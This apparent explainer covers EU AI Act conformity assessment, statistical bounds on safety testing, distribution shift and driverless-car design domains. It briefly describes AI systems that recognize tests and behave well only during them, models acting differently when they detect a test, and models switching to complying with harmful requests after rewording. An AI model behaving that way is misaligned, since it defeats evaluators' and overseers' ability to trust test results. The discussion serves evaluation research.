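# One-time conformity assessment and AI behavior that changes after the test

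## What one-time conformity assessment is and what it assumes

Conformity assessment is how a manufacturer shows, before selling a product, that it meets the legal requirements. The European Union requires it for toys, lifts, medical devices, electrical appliances and many other goods. In 2024 the EU extended it to certain AI systems through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. As defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, it is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements.

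The demonstration takes place at one time and concerns one version of the product, but people can then use the product for years. This gap between demonstration and use rarely matters for an ordinary appliance, but it can matter a great deal for software that learned its behavior from data.

### Certification under European product law

Most EU product laws follow a 2008 template, the New Legislative Framework. Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues at Germany's national accreditation body describe its two parts in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). Regulation 765/2008 organizes accreditation, in which one public body per country checks the competence of the mostly private organizations that test and certify. Decision 768/2008 provides model definitions and duties, and eight assessment procedures called modules A to H. Each sectoral law uses the modules that suit its products.

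A law on this template states only essential requirements, in broad terms, such as that an appliance must not give its user a shock or that an AI system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write the details into harmonized standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law automatically presumes that manufacturers who rely on the standard comply, which lawyers call the presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but must then make the whole case for compliance itself.

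The module determines who checks the product. Under Module A, the manufacturer does it. Other modules require a notified body, an organization appointed by a national authority and working under contract to the manufacturer. The logic is clearest when Modules B and C are used together. A notified body examines a specimen of the design and certifies the type, and the manufacturer then promises that every unit it produces will match that type.

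Under every module, the manufacturer finally signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim that the product conforms, and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement and is not awarded by any authority. Jacobs and colleagues add that the mark gives no protection against product liability, and that a completed assessment often does not justify concluding that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement.

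### The AI Act's three routes

The Act requires conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, which come in two kinds. The first kind consists of regulated products and their safety components, where a law listed in Annex I requires a third party to assess the product. The second consists of systems with one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of the first kind, and exam scoring, the sorting of job applications by software, and credit scoring as examples of the second.

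The provider, the company that develops the system and places it on the market, is responsible for the assessment. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, has other duties. The provider also specifies the system's intended purpose, and the assessment refers to that purpose. The provider must show compliance with Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

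For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the provider does its own assessment. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition, prescribes "internal control" for points 2 to 8 of that annex, which cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Under the short procedure in *Annex VI*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring after sale match that documentation. Test results are part of the documentation. A company that sells software for sorting job applications can therefore certify it without any outside review.

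Biometric systems, listed in point 1 of Annex III, have a stricter rule. A provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonized standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. Under the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*, that body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where relevant. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must run adequate tests itself. As a last resort, and on a reasoned request, it can get access to the trained model and its parameters. The certificate it issues identifies the system and states any conditions of validity. Afterwards the body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again during an audit.

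AI inside regulated products goes through the assessment procedure in existing product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Jacobs and colleagues criticized the original rule because some of the existing procedures included no check of the provider's organization. They also criticized the Commission's proposed fix, which would have let other procedures omit examination of the AI system itself. The final rule, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), largely resolves both problems by adding assessment and surveillance of the quality management system and keeping the examination of the technical file. The regulation also moved machinery from this group to a separate list with vehicles and aviation, for which the Act's requirements will be introduced through amendments to the sectoral laws.

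That regulation also delayed the timetable. The classification rules, the requirements and the providers' duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in products under Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same new dates. So as of December 2026, the Act has not yet required any provider to take a high-risk system through these routes.

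Late standards were one official reason for the delay. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. That standard covers how the provider's organization manages quality. The standards on accuracy and robustness, which would specify how to test the system itself, were still in development in October.

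### From the test to the product in use

A certificate rests on the inference that the product will meet the requirement in use because this version met it on these tests. This inference extends from a finite number of completed trials to all later use, in conditions the tester has not seen.

This is a good inference for a kettle. A laboratory runs the kettle somewhat above its rated power, lets it boil dry and measures the current that leaks to the casing. Only a few quantities affect the outcome, and engineers know which ones. The kettle also responds to them smoothly and mostly in one direction. If the casing stays cool enough at the highest power, it stays cool enough at every lower power, so a few trials at the extremes cover everything in between. The next kettle off the line has the same metal and thermostat, and any parts that wear out do so slowly and in ways that an endurance test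 can reproduce.

A system that sorts job applications has no such extremes. Its behavior depends on a very large number of parameters, which training adjusted until the outputs fitted past examples. Handling a difficult application correctly does not guarantee that the system will handle easier ones correctly, and two applications that look alike to a recruiter may receive quite different scores. A test on 5,000 applications directly checks only those 5,000. Extending the result to the next application requires a statistical inference, which holds only if that application comes from the same source as the tested ones.

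Unlike kettles, copies of a fixed model are exact and do not wear out, so bad production batches, which much of product law exists to prevent, are rarely a problem. The amending regulation relies on this kind of constancy. Under its recital 39, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it may sell further units of the same "type and model" without certification as long as the design stays the same. For a kettle, an unchanged design is reasonable evidence of unchanged behavior. In a learned system, an unchanged design fixes how the system responds to each input, but not which inputs arrive or whether the response is still the right one.

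Jacobs and colleagues call a mere examination of the product "inconclusive" for continuously learning systems and for black-box systems, meaning those whose workings an examiner cannot follow. A system that keeps learning may change after the examination, while a black box may stay the same and still do something nobody predicted. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) go further for AI agents, which plan and carry out chains of actions with external tools, concluding that a high-risk agent whose behavior drifts untraceably cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

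The Act was written with much of this in mind. The amending regulation lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the requirements address, and the Act imposes duties that continue after the assessment. The main ones are in *Article 9* and *Article 17*, both in the European Commission's edition. Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life, including evaluation of risks found in the usage data that Article 72 obliges the provider to collect. It also requires testing before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a pass depends on how often the system behaves as required. Article 17 requires a quality management system with procedures for testing before, during and after development, for handling modifications, for monitoring and for reporting serious incidents.

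So the Act requires more than a single test, but the continuing duties fall mainly on the provider's own staff, and outside checks on how well they perform them are uneven. Under Annex VII, a notified body returns to audit, and this now also happens for AI in regulated products. Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control has no equivalent. Public authorities can investigate a system assessed under internal control after it reaches the market, but they don't audit it on a schedule. For most of the uses in Annex III, the inference that a system will behave in use as it did in testing therefore rests on the provider's own tests and later monitoring.

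### Distribution shift

The most familiar way for such an inference to go wrong is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which someone trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. A system takes an input *x*, such as a loan application, and should predict an outcome *y*, such as whether the borrower repays. A test draws pairs (*x*, *y*) from some joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*), and the measured error rate is an average over that distribution. Under distribution shift, the pairs that arise in use come from a different distribution. A joint distribution factors as *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*), or equally as *p*(*y*) · *p*(*x* | *y*), and the three standard forms of shift differ in which factor changes.

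- **Covariate shift** changes the inputs, *p*(*x*), while the relation *p*(*y* | *x*) holds. An employer tests a sorting system on applications from recent graduates and then uses it on people in mid-career.
- **Label shift** changes the frequency of outcomes, *p*(*y*), while each outcome still looks the same, so that *p*(*x* | *y*) holds. A screening tool that catches 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones is right in half its alarms where 10% of patients are ill, and in only one alarm out of twelve where 1% are.
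- **Concept shift** changes the relation itself, *p*(*y* | *x*). After interest rates rise, borrowers with the same income and the same debts default more often.

In practice the forms mix, but some are easier to notice than others. A provider can see a change in the inputs by comparing new applications with old ones. A pure change in the relation between inputs and outcomes leaves the inputs unchanged, so the provider can detect it only from the outcomes, which may take years to observe for a loan. All three forms can occur while the deployer keeps strictly to the intended purpose, because "credit scoring" specifies a task but not the mixture of borrowers or the state of the economy.

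### Four ways the inference can fail

Distribution shift is only one of the ways in which a product can pass honestly and then disappoint. Sorted by cause, there are four.

If the provider replaces the model behind a service, or the system keeps learning from its users, the certificate no longer describes the system in use. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but that term excludes changes the provider planned and documented in advance.

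**The context changes** in any of the three forms above, while the system stays the same. For example, a credit model developed when interest rates were low is still used during a recession.

**Using the system changes the context.** Once applicants learn which phrases a sorting system favors, they write those phrases, which then no longer help separate good candidates from bad ones. A test on past applications cannot show this because those applicants were not yet writing for the system.

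**The test did not distinguish the intended goal from another.** Suppose the sorting system was meant to find applicants who would do the job well but learned to favor those who resemble earlier hires. If the test cases come from the same company's records, the two goals may produce nearly the same ranking, and the system passes. When such a system later meets new conditions and competently pursues the wrong goal, researchers call it goal misgeneralization. A system that recognizes tests and behaves well only during them presents the same problem, because its test results match those of a system that behaves well everywhere. These failures don't require any change after certification. The evidence was already inadequate when the provider signed the declaration, and repeating the same tests would produce the same pass.

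## How far a passed test predicts deployed behavior

Suppose a provider tests its system for sorting job applications on 300 applications and finds no errors. The provider can use this result to calculate a statistical upper limit on how often the system fails on applications like those 300. Applying that limit to the applications employers will receive requires assuming that they are similar to the tested ones, and the test results cannot justify that assumption.

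### What counting failures can show

Treat each test case as an independent trial that fails with the same unknown probability. If *k* of *n* trials fail, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the value *U* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *U*ⁱ · (1 − *U*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *k*.

The left side is the probability of *k* or fewer failures in a system whose true failure rate is *U*. If the true rate were higher than *U*, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. This limit is called the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its certificates on this bound, and a system passes if *U* is no higher than the permitted error rate. The 95% means that the method puts the limit below the true rate in at most 5% of tests, not that a particular system has a 95% probability of being safe.

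With no failures, the equation simplifies to (1 − *U*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 300 clean trials this gives 0.99%, so the provider can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A system that fails once in 200 cases would pass such a test without an error 22% of the time. *U* is approximately 3/*n*, so lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts as 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials for limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Any failure raises the limit, to 1.6% for one error in 300 trials and 2.6% for three.

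The provider must also settle the test plan in advance. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. If the provider keeps drawing new sets of 300, it has a 63% chance of at least one failure-free run within twenty attempts. Reporting only that run would invalidate the calculation.

Independent trials are hard to obtain. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against counting pages from one bank statement, or invoices on one supplier's template, as separate trials, because a system that misreads one will probably misread the rest. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction to safety tests of language models, whose prompts often come in families of paraphrases. The correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,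 where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same family. For families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones.

Published results often omit the information needed to make this correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card reported results only by prompt. Readers therefore can't work out the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

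The law also doesn't set a maximum for *U*. Article 9 of the AI Act requires testing against predefined thresholds, but Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that none of the major AI frameworks, including the Act, specifies an acceptable failure rate as a number. They propose that a public authority set both the number and the range of inputs it covers, and that systems then be tested statistically against them. Unless a future standard sets a figure, a provider under internal control chooses both the test and the threshold.

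A provider that chooses a strict threshold risks having a good system fail for lack of data. Priye and colleagues calculate that a system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 test cases for an 80% chance of passing when the limit is 10%. Certifying fifty groups of cases at once, so that one bad group is not missed because the average is good, takes 450 cases per group. If the true error rate is 9%, just under the limit, it takes 13,407 per group.

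### Harms too rare for testing

These numbers are manageable for errors that occur once in a hundred cases. For rarer ones, a clean test soon stops distinguishing safe systems from unsafe ones. Kaur calculated how likely a language model with a given rate of harmful outputs is to produce none at all during a test:

| True rate of harmful outputs | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
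| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Passing a test of either size is good evidence against a harm that occurs once in a hundred responses, but close to useless as evidence against one that occurs once in ten thousand. A service with millions of users would produce the rarer harm every day.

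The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which treats each mile as a trial. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher, a company would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Any death would increase the mileage required. To estimate a fatality rate at the human level to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety from fatal crashes before the cars are sold.

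Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so the company does not publish one. Crashes that seriously injure or kill someone are common enough to compare. Waymo's cars had 0.01 of them per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers there. But Waymo collected it while already carrying passengers and across many software releases, so it could not have supported a certificate for any one version before launch.

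Some branches of engineering demand far lower failure rates. According to Levy and Perl, aviation standards allow a critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion runs by sampling alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. Engineers testing ordinary software can need fewer runs, because they can prove mathematically that most inputs cannot cause a failure and sample only the rest. Levy and Perl consider exact proofs impractical for neural networks of more than a few thousand neurons, which rules out most modern systems.

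A skilled search for failures can sometimes replace a large number of test prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign by expert attackers that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If a fixed list of prompts drew harmful outputs from a dangerous model once in 1,000 prompts, and from an acceptable model half as often, it would need about 4,400 clean results for the same effect. The rates are invented, and measuring them for a real campaign requires a reference model known to be dangerous. The calculation also overstates the evidence if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

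### When use differs from the test

The binomial limit assumes that test cases come from the same mix of situations as cases in use. Kaur argues that a test result puts no limit on failures in use unless some assumption links the test to use. For example, a system might always fail in one kind of situation that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of use. It would almost certainly pass the test and then fail nearly every time in use.

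How far the failure rate can move depends on how much the two mixes differ and on how unevenly the system performs. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proves a bound that combines the two. Divide the possible situations into contexts, and let *f*(*c*) be the system's failure rate in context *c*. That context makes up a share *q*(*c*) of the test and a share *r*(*c*) of use. The tested failure rate is then Σ *q*(*c*) *f*(*c*), the deployed rate is Σ *r*(*c*) *f*(*c*), and

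deployed − tested = Σ [*r*(*c*) − *q*(*c*)] · *f*(*c*).

The shares in each mix add up to 1, so the differences in brackets add up to 0. Subtracting the same constant from every *f*(*c*) therefore leaves the sum unchanged. Take as the constant the midpoint between the highest and lowest failure rates, *f*max and *f*min. Every remaining term is then at most half the spread, (*f*max − *f*min)/2, in size, which gives

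|deployed − tested| ≤ ½ Σ |*r*(*c*) − *q*(*c*)| · (*f*max − *f*min).

The quantity ½ Σ |*r*(*c*) − *q*(*c*)| is the total variation distance between the two mixes. It equals the share of cases that would have to move to a different context to turn one mix into the other, so it is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes that share no contexts.

Suppose a system fails in 0.5% of cases in the contexts its provider tested and 30% of cases in a context the provider left out. If that context makes up 20% of use, the deployed failure rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.4%, almost thirteen times the tested rate. The total variation distance is 0.2 and the spread is 29.5 percentage points, so the bound on the increase is 5.9 points, which equals the actual increase.

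A larger test of the same kind would not have helped. Testing a million cases would give the provider a very precise estimate of the 0.5% failure rate in tested contexts, but no information about the 30% rate in untested ones. If the provider knows only that untested contexts make up a fifth of use, it has to allow for failure every time in those contexts, so it can claim only that the deployed failure rate is at most 20.4%. Even that limit assumes that failure rates within each context stay the same after the test.

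A model can behave differently in deployment even when the context differs only slightly from the test. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5 to 20% of cases after minor changes to the form of a prompt. A test that covers every topic but puts each request in only one form can therefore miss many cases in which the model would comply.

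Few studies measure the gap directly, since doing so requires testing the same models again under new conditions. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, using models that work out a person's position in a disused silver mine from a smartphone's magnetic readings. Researchers in this field usually split one set of recordings at random into training and test data. This practice overstated performance by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 compared with tests on a phone that was absent from training, and by 0.41 compared with tests on a person who was absent from training. This was partly because overlapping stretches of the same recording ended up in both the training and test data.

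The team returned after 34 months to test the unchanged models with a newer phone and a person whose recordings had not been used in training. On the part of the route that was still accessible, 95% of 299 repeated training runs produced models with a precision of at least 0.39, more than sixteen times chance. The models had therefore kept much of their performance, but nobody could have predicted how much from the original random split of the data.

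### Correcting the estimate by reweighting

A provider that knows how the mix of contexts in use differs from the mix in the test can estimate the deployed error rate instead of only bounding it. It can multiply each test result from context *c* by *r*(*c*)/*q*(*c*), so that contexts count in proportion to their share of use. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test applications come from recent graduates, with 9 errors, and 100 come from people in mid-career, with 6 errors. The raw error rate is 1.5%. For an employer that receives equal numbers of both, reweighting counts each graduate 0.56 times and each mid-career applicant 5 times, which gives an expected error rate of 3.5%.

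The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one because 100 of the 1,000 cases account for half of it. By a common rule of thumb, the reweighted cases provide about as much information as 360 cases drawn from the right mix.

Reweighting corrects the estimate only if the provider knows each context's share of use, the system fails as often within each context as it did in the test, and the test includes every context that occurs in use. If a context is missing from the test, *q*(*c*) is zero, so the weight is undefined and there is no test result to apply it to. In the earlier example, no weighting of the tested cases could have shown the 30% failure rate.

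The method's failure is harder to notice under concept shift. If the mix of loan applications stays the same but a larger share of borrowers default, every weight is 1 and the calculation returns the old estimate.

Waymo makes this kind of correction when it compares its cars with human drivers. Crash rates differ between parts of a city, so the company weights the human rates by where its own cars drive. Time of day matters too, but Waymo cannot adjust for it because the human mileage figures are annual averages. And since none of its cities gets much snow, neither set of data includes driving in snow, so reweighting cannot show how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

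### What happens to a certificate after a shift

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye and colleagues tested whether a statistical certificate still holds after such changes. They studied gates, which are systems that answer only when their confidence is high enough and otherwise pass the case on, for example to a human. A certificate states that a gate's answers are correct at least 90% of the time. Meeting that threshold reduces coverage, the share of cases the gate answers, because a stricter gate passes on more of them.

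The researchers tested shift on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, some of which fall outside what the assistant can do. They trained five models and repeated each experiment thirty times per model. In one group of experiments, they changed only how common these out-of-scope requests were, which the previous section called a label shift. When such requests rose to 30% of the total, the precision of the old certified gate fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact proportions restored precision to 93.5%, but the gate then answered only 45.5% of requests. When a classifier had to estimate the weights, the gate answered 68.7% of requests with 86.7% precision, which was below the target. Reweighting thus worked when the researchers knew the new proportions exactly, but a provider usually won't know them.

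In other experiments they left the requests alone and turned a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors, as if the right answers had changed. Reweighting could not correct for this because the inputs looked the same as before. With the shift at 5%, recertifying on newly labeled data restored precision to 91.3% at a coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, no repetition produced a certifiable gate, and a monitor was slow to detect even smaller shifts. These shifts were artificial and came from a single dataset, so the percentages will not carry over to other systems. But it is mathematically impossible for reweighting to repair the second kind of change, whatever the dataset.

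### Open-ended chat

All these methods assume that use has a definite mix of contexts, even if the provider knows it only roughly. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that nobody can take this for granted with a general chatbot. Writing down a probability distribution over possible inputs gives no reason to think that future conversations will follow it. What users type next depends on their choices, the interface, the task and the model's last reply, and records of past conversations do not show how these will combine in future. Without a justified link between the evaluation and future conversations, they conclude, nobody can defend an average benchmark score as a guarantee for the intended use. In terms of the transfer bound, the provider has no *r*(*c*) from which to calculate a distance.

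Current safety tests are not samples of ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and less than 0.06 against the real queries. Kaur adds that the test prompts may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

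The best reply to Mukundan and colleagues is that a provider can sample conversations without a model of how they arise. Last month's conversations are a finite collection, and a random sample from it supports the binomial limit for that collection, whatever produced it. deVadoss proposes audits on this principle, with cases drawn from real traffic. To extend the result to next month, the provider need only assume that next month's conversations will be much like last month's. That assumption is far weaker than a model of everything users might type, and the provider can check it as new conversations come in.

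This answers the objection for a system already in use. But a conformity assessment takes place before the system is in use, when there are no conversations with it to sample. The provider can use conversations with an earlier model or run a limited trial. However, trial users may differ from later customers, and conversations with the new model will differ somewhat from those with the old one because people respond to what a model writes. The objection therefore still largely applies to a general chatbot before launch.

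Mukundan and colleagues still support assessment. They allow that a provider may be able to describe and defend the mix of inputs in a bounded workflow, which seems plausible for an assistant that only reschedules hospital appointments. For other workflows, they would accept tests of particular scenarios as support for narrower claims. Such a test can show that a system handled certain kinds of request correctly, without anyone having to estimate how often those requests will arise. They want regulators to require that each claim specify the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions it covers, with evidence that connects the tests to those boundaries.

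## Operational design domains and the boundary of a certification claim

Developers of automated vehicles limit their safety claims to certain roads, weather and times of day, because a limited claim is easier to defend than one about all use. They call this set of conditions the operational design domain, or ODD, and they design the car to hand over to a person or stop when those conditions end.

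### What an ODD contains

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from *J3016* (2021), the driving automation vocabulary published by the engineering society SAE International. *J3016* defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road or traffic features. One example in *J3016* is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

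The level of automation determines who must act at the edge of the ODD. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises it throughout. A Level 3 system drives unsupervised inside its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system can bring itself to a safe stop without help.

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides a common hierarchy of attributes for describing operational design domains (ODDs). Static attributes cover the road, its junctions and signs, and special zones, while dynamic attributes cover weather, light, connectivity and other traffic. The standard also distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the conditions a vehicle will face where its operator wants to use it. At Level 5, the highest level of driving automation, the ODD is unlimited.

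A small ODD for an imaginary driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital might look like this:

| Attribute | Permitted condition | How the shuttle checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Road | One mapped 4 km route on two-lane streets | Satellite position and map |
| Roadworks | None that close a lane | Cameras and notices from the city |
| Rain | Up to 5 mm per hour, no snow or ice | Rain sensor, thermometer, weather service |
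| Visibility | At least 100 m | Laser scanner |
| Light | Daylight or working street lights | Cameras |
| Traffic | Cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians | Cameras and laser scanner |
| Own speed | At most 30 km/h | Wheel sensors |

Each line names something people can observe or measure, so two inspectors at the roadside should agree on whether the shuttle is inside its ODD. ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle development, points out that the scenarios a vehicle may encounter depend on its ODD. The list therefore also guides testing, and this shuttle does not have to be tested on a motorway.

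### From specification to a safe stop

Guidance from the University of York describes how an ODD supports a safety claim. The vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then hands control to a driver or reaches a "minimum risk condition", typically a safe stop. Each of these steps can fail, and if the developer cannot demonstrate enough safety inside the conditions, it may have to narrow them.

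The specification can omit a condition that matters. The shuttle's ODD does not list low sun, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, so every listed attribute can still be in range when either occurs. Developers can add a condition once they know about the problem, but they write the first list from the problems they can foresee.

Tests inside the ODD can't cover every combination of conditions. Suppose the shuttle's testers divide the route into ten segments and distinguish four densities of traffic and three bands each of rain, visibility and light. That makes 10 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,080 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in each combination, the testers would need 299 runs of each without a failure, or 322,920 runs in all. They could instead test every pair of values together at least once, which takes at least 40 runs, but they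 might then miss a failure that occurs only when rain, poor light and heavy traffic coincide. If the vehicle reliably stays within its ODD, the transfer bound doesn't have to cover contexts outside it, but the mix of contexts inside the ODD can still differ from the mix in the test.

Detecting an exit from the ODD is harder than checking a list of conditions because the system often needs advance warning. A car at 100 km/h covers about 280 meters in ten seconds, so if a driver needs that long to take over, the system must recognize the end of its ODD at least that far ahead. Sensors also miss some conditions. A thin layer of ice can look like wet asphalt to a camera, and a thermometer shows only that ice is possible.

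SAE International also leaves some discretion in what counts as an exit from the operational design domain. The driving system determines whether a temporary change in conditions requires it to hand over or stop. In one example, a Level 3 car that needs visible lane lines continues through a short stretch of worn markings using a digital map and the vehicle ahead, and requests a takeover only when a longer stretch follows. Requesting a takeover at every patch of faded paint would make the car impractical, but this arrangement means that the software under assessment also decides when it has left the conditions the assessment covers.

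Waymo met this problem on freeways in 2026. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, announced a recall because Waymo's software might let a car enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. The permanent remedy will include software that detects when a car is in such a zone. Because its cars could not yet do this reliably, Waymo restricted freeway driving in the meantime, using a wider boundary that the cars could find on a map.

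The response can fail even when detection works. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars off faster roads where and when the flood risk is high. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), covers 3,791 vehicles and describes this as a change to the "approved scope of operation", a term close in meaning to ODD.

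A stop in the current lane, which SAE International allows as a minimal risk condition, may be reasonable on the shuttle's route but dangerous on a motorway. Handing over to a person works only if that person is paying attention and understands the situation.

### A crash outside the design conditions

In a well-known American case, the system had no effective boundary. Early on 1 March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla Model 3 using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit a truck's trailer at 69 mph as the truck crossed the highway from a private driveway. The car's driver neither braked nor steered away, and died.

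The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, published its findings in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. It gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also criticized Tesla for failing to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) reports that the road differed from those conditions because about 34 intersections and private driveways joined a five-mile stretch of it.

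This exit from the design domain would have been easy to detect, because navigation maps record where side roads join a highway. Tesla had defined a domain but let drivers use the system outside it. The NTSB also faulted NHTSA for having no method of verifying that manufacturers build in limits to prevent such use. A regulator that accepts a claim about stated conditions needs evidence that the product stays within them.

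### A failure inside the approved domain

Waymo had a different kind of problem with school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. In 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses but drove on too soon.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its engineers had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and moved off to clear the road. The first known case occurred on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It updated the software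 in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

The filing does not mention any car leaving the ODD. The cars were on streets where Waymo normally ran its driverless service, and the remedy changed the software without adding limits on where or when they could drive. Waymo's long record had not revealed the problem either. According to NHTSA, its system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but those miles came before the release that introduced the behavior.

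The update did not end the violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. Road and weather conditions were favorable, with daylight, a clear sky and a dry road. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent a remote employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

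On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the defect. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents took place after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later cases, but the Austin incident suggests that their causes may differ from those of the first ones.

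### The UN regulation on automated driving

Regulators have begun to require ODDs. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted on two parallel texts. One is a global technical regulation, which signatories, including the United States, are expected to take up through their own procedures, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The other is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists cars, buses and trucks among the vehicles Regulation No. 185 covers.

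Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News (2026) reported in June that the new rules would probably take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives a later date for No. 185. The notice, issued on 30 July, gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

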